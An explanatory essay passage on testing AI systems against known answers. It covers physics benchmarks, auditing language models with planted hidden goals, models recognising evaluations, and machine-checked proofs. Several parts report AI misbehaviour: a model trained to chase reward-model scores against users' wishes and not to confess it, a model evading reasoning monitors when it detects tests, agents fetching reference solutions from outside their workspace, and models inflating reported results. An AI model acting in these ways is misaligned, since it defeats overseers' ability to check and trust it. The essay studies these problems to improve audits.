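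Specialists can also make new problems from their own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems from current research in theoretical physics, with answers that were hard to guess and, as far as the team knew, unpublished. Many contributors took a calculation they had already published and changed its conditions. One problem changes a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, and the new calculation took one of the original physicists about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access each model solved 46, so both had evidently memorised much of the literature behind the problems.

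Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected solution matched Astra's. An answer key with errors underrates solvers that are more accurate than the key, as an unconverged reference would have underrated Koehler and Thuerey's networks. The correction may also have been one-sided, because a disagreement between model and specialist prompted a second look, while a mistake they shared would have counted as a success. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading also revealed broken evaluations in physics, and that the leading benchmarks are close to saturated.

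No agent solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. This is backward generation, because the problem's maker knew the equation from the start. The problem was easy to make but hard to solve, although Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution also relies on a loose reading of the question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, changed the theoretical assumptions behind physics results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without tools, the models solved between 19 and 74 per cent of these modified problems. They solved between 49 and 68 per cent of the problems that only asked them to derive published results, so a test using only published results would have shown much smaller differences between the models.

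Known answers can also test a model's judgement of other people's work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes giving the model a verified case and copies of it with one fact changed. The verified case tests for false alarms, since a model that always found fault would spot every altered copy. In a pilot with an organic chemistry experiment, the free version of ChatGPT noticed three of five intended errors when Lavinda asked it only to evaluate the results. It noticed the other two, a wrong amount of oxidant and a wrong scale, after she wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. In the scale case, it then repeated a wrong conclusion in its corrected calculation. It also raised speculative doubts about the verified case, though it kept the right yield.

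The pilot is exploratory. It consists of six conversations with a model that Lavinda could not identify. She scored the answers herself, knowing which cases were altered, and three of the five altered copies differed in more than the intended fact. The pilot shows how the procedure works but cannot be used to estimate a detection rate.

### Planting the answer inside a model

Some researchers want to inspect a model itself, to find out how it computes its outputs or whether it has goals its makers did not intend. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model, so these researchers build models for which the answer is known.

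Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Suppose the program reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. The tester knows which part of the network marks each x and which part averages the marks, so they can check an interpretability method's explanation of each part. Compiled networks are far tidier than trained ones, and a method may work only because of that tidiness. Partly for this reason, Gupta and colleagues made InterpBench in 2024 by training networks to follow known algorithms with weights more like those of ordinary networks.

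Testing for hidden goals requires a different kind of constructed problem. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed the automatic scoring systems used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. Four teams who did not know this then examined the model. Three found the objective, and the fourth, the only team without access to the model's weights and training data, did not. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that the same study also compared eight auditing techniques, and that another study in 2025 used models trained to keep a secret. The four-team experiment shows that an audit can succeed, but with one planted objective it is too small to estimate how often audits would.

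*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger sample of 56 language models that have implanted hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent much. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under examination. Tools that examine the network's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's answers.

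### How natural the planted traits are

The results in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made the audit harder still. Similarly, the size of the patches in planted spin glasses largely determined whether a D-Wave machine could solve them. An auditing method's success rate therefore depends partly on the planting method, and nobody knows which planting method, if any, makes a trait as hard to find as one that arises unintentionally in ordinary training.

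Planting a trait in a model can also leave traces that a natural trait might lack. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a narrow subject shifts its internal activity even on unrelated text, and that an investigator can work out the subject from the shift. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed this trace. An auditing method that relies on the trace would score well on many planted models but might find nothing in a model whose traits arose naturally.

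The instructions to the auditor can make the task artificial too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor reads a model's answers to a set of questions and tries to name its hidden behaviour. The auditor knows that the model may have had exactly one such behaviour inserted, and it is instructed to commit to the most likely candidate even on weak evidence. Someone auditing a newly trained model doesn't know how many unintended traits to expect, and those traits may be weak, may overlap, and may take more than a sentence or two to describe.

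Not all of these differences make planted models easier tests. Training a model not to confess a planted trait probably makes that trait harder to find than a natural one the model was not trained to conceal. Failure on the easiest planted models is a good reason to distrust a method. Success across several ways of planting traits is better evidence than success on one, just as several families of reward function would test Schrödinger bridge solvers better than one.

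### When the model recognises a test

Numerical analysts know how the bar program is built, so they can be sure that it treats a test heater the same way as a real one. Nobody can be sure of this with a language model, which may respond differently when a question looks like a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

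Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real cases, recognises 90 per cent of tests, and behaves well whenever it recognises one. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of their tests. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 10 per cent. To correct it, the testers would need to know how often the model recognises a test without showing it, and they have no reference answer for that.

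Some agents also look for the reference solutions. In early runs of the finite-element study by Hamdi and colleagues, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers blocked access to the local copies. The agents still had internet access, and some downloaded files from the public repository of the benchmark's earlier version. Conventional solvers don't do this, and a tester who compares only the final output would not notice it.

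Another problem is that developers can train a model on cases similar to those in a test it did badly on, raising its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports an example with older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas raised the score on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looks much less like the test, cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles it should follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

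Alfarano and colleagues' network for Lyapunov functions had the same weakness. It did far better on problems generated in the same way as its training data than on other problems. The remedy for a solver is to test it on problems from another source, but for a language model those problems must differ from the training cases in situation as well as wording. The test stops being independent once developers train against it too.

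### Answers that a computer can check

Some of these difficulties disappear when the answer can be checked directly, as a proposed factorisation can. Mathematical proof is the most important example, but a proof in ordinary language still needs a competent reader. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The withheld human proofs showed that each problem had a solution, but they could not serve as an answer key because a correct proof may take a different route, as one system's did on a problem about randomly driven PDEs. Thirty specialists therefore refereed the systems' 39 proofs, with two or three on each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof. The referees often found that a proof set out the routine steps in detail but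 passed quickly over the hardest one.

Lean checks every step of a proof automatically and rejects any gap, so an AI system can be judged on problems whose answers nobody knew beforehand. Chandra and colleagues cite two results by AI agents from 2026. One solves the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem by showing that a viscous flow can develop a singularity in finite time, and OpenAI released a formal proof with it. The other, formalised in Lean, concerns an infinite grid whose links are open or closed at random. It shows that there is no infinite connected cluster of open links exactly at the threshold where such clusters first become possible.

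Neither result depends on extrapolating from tractable cases, because the check applies to the hard problem itself. The check is also valid whether or not the model recognised a test or had trained on similar problems. The remaining risk is that the formal statement is incorrect. Lean checks that a proof establishes the accompanying statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended, much as the MOOSE checker needed a correct specification.

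No such check exists for most of what people want to know about a general-purpose system, such as whether it will report its failures. Owen and Bye had to read transcripts and review the work themselves to find out how the two models had inflated their results. This method takes expert time and works only as long as the transcripts show what the model was doing.
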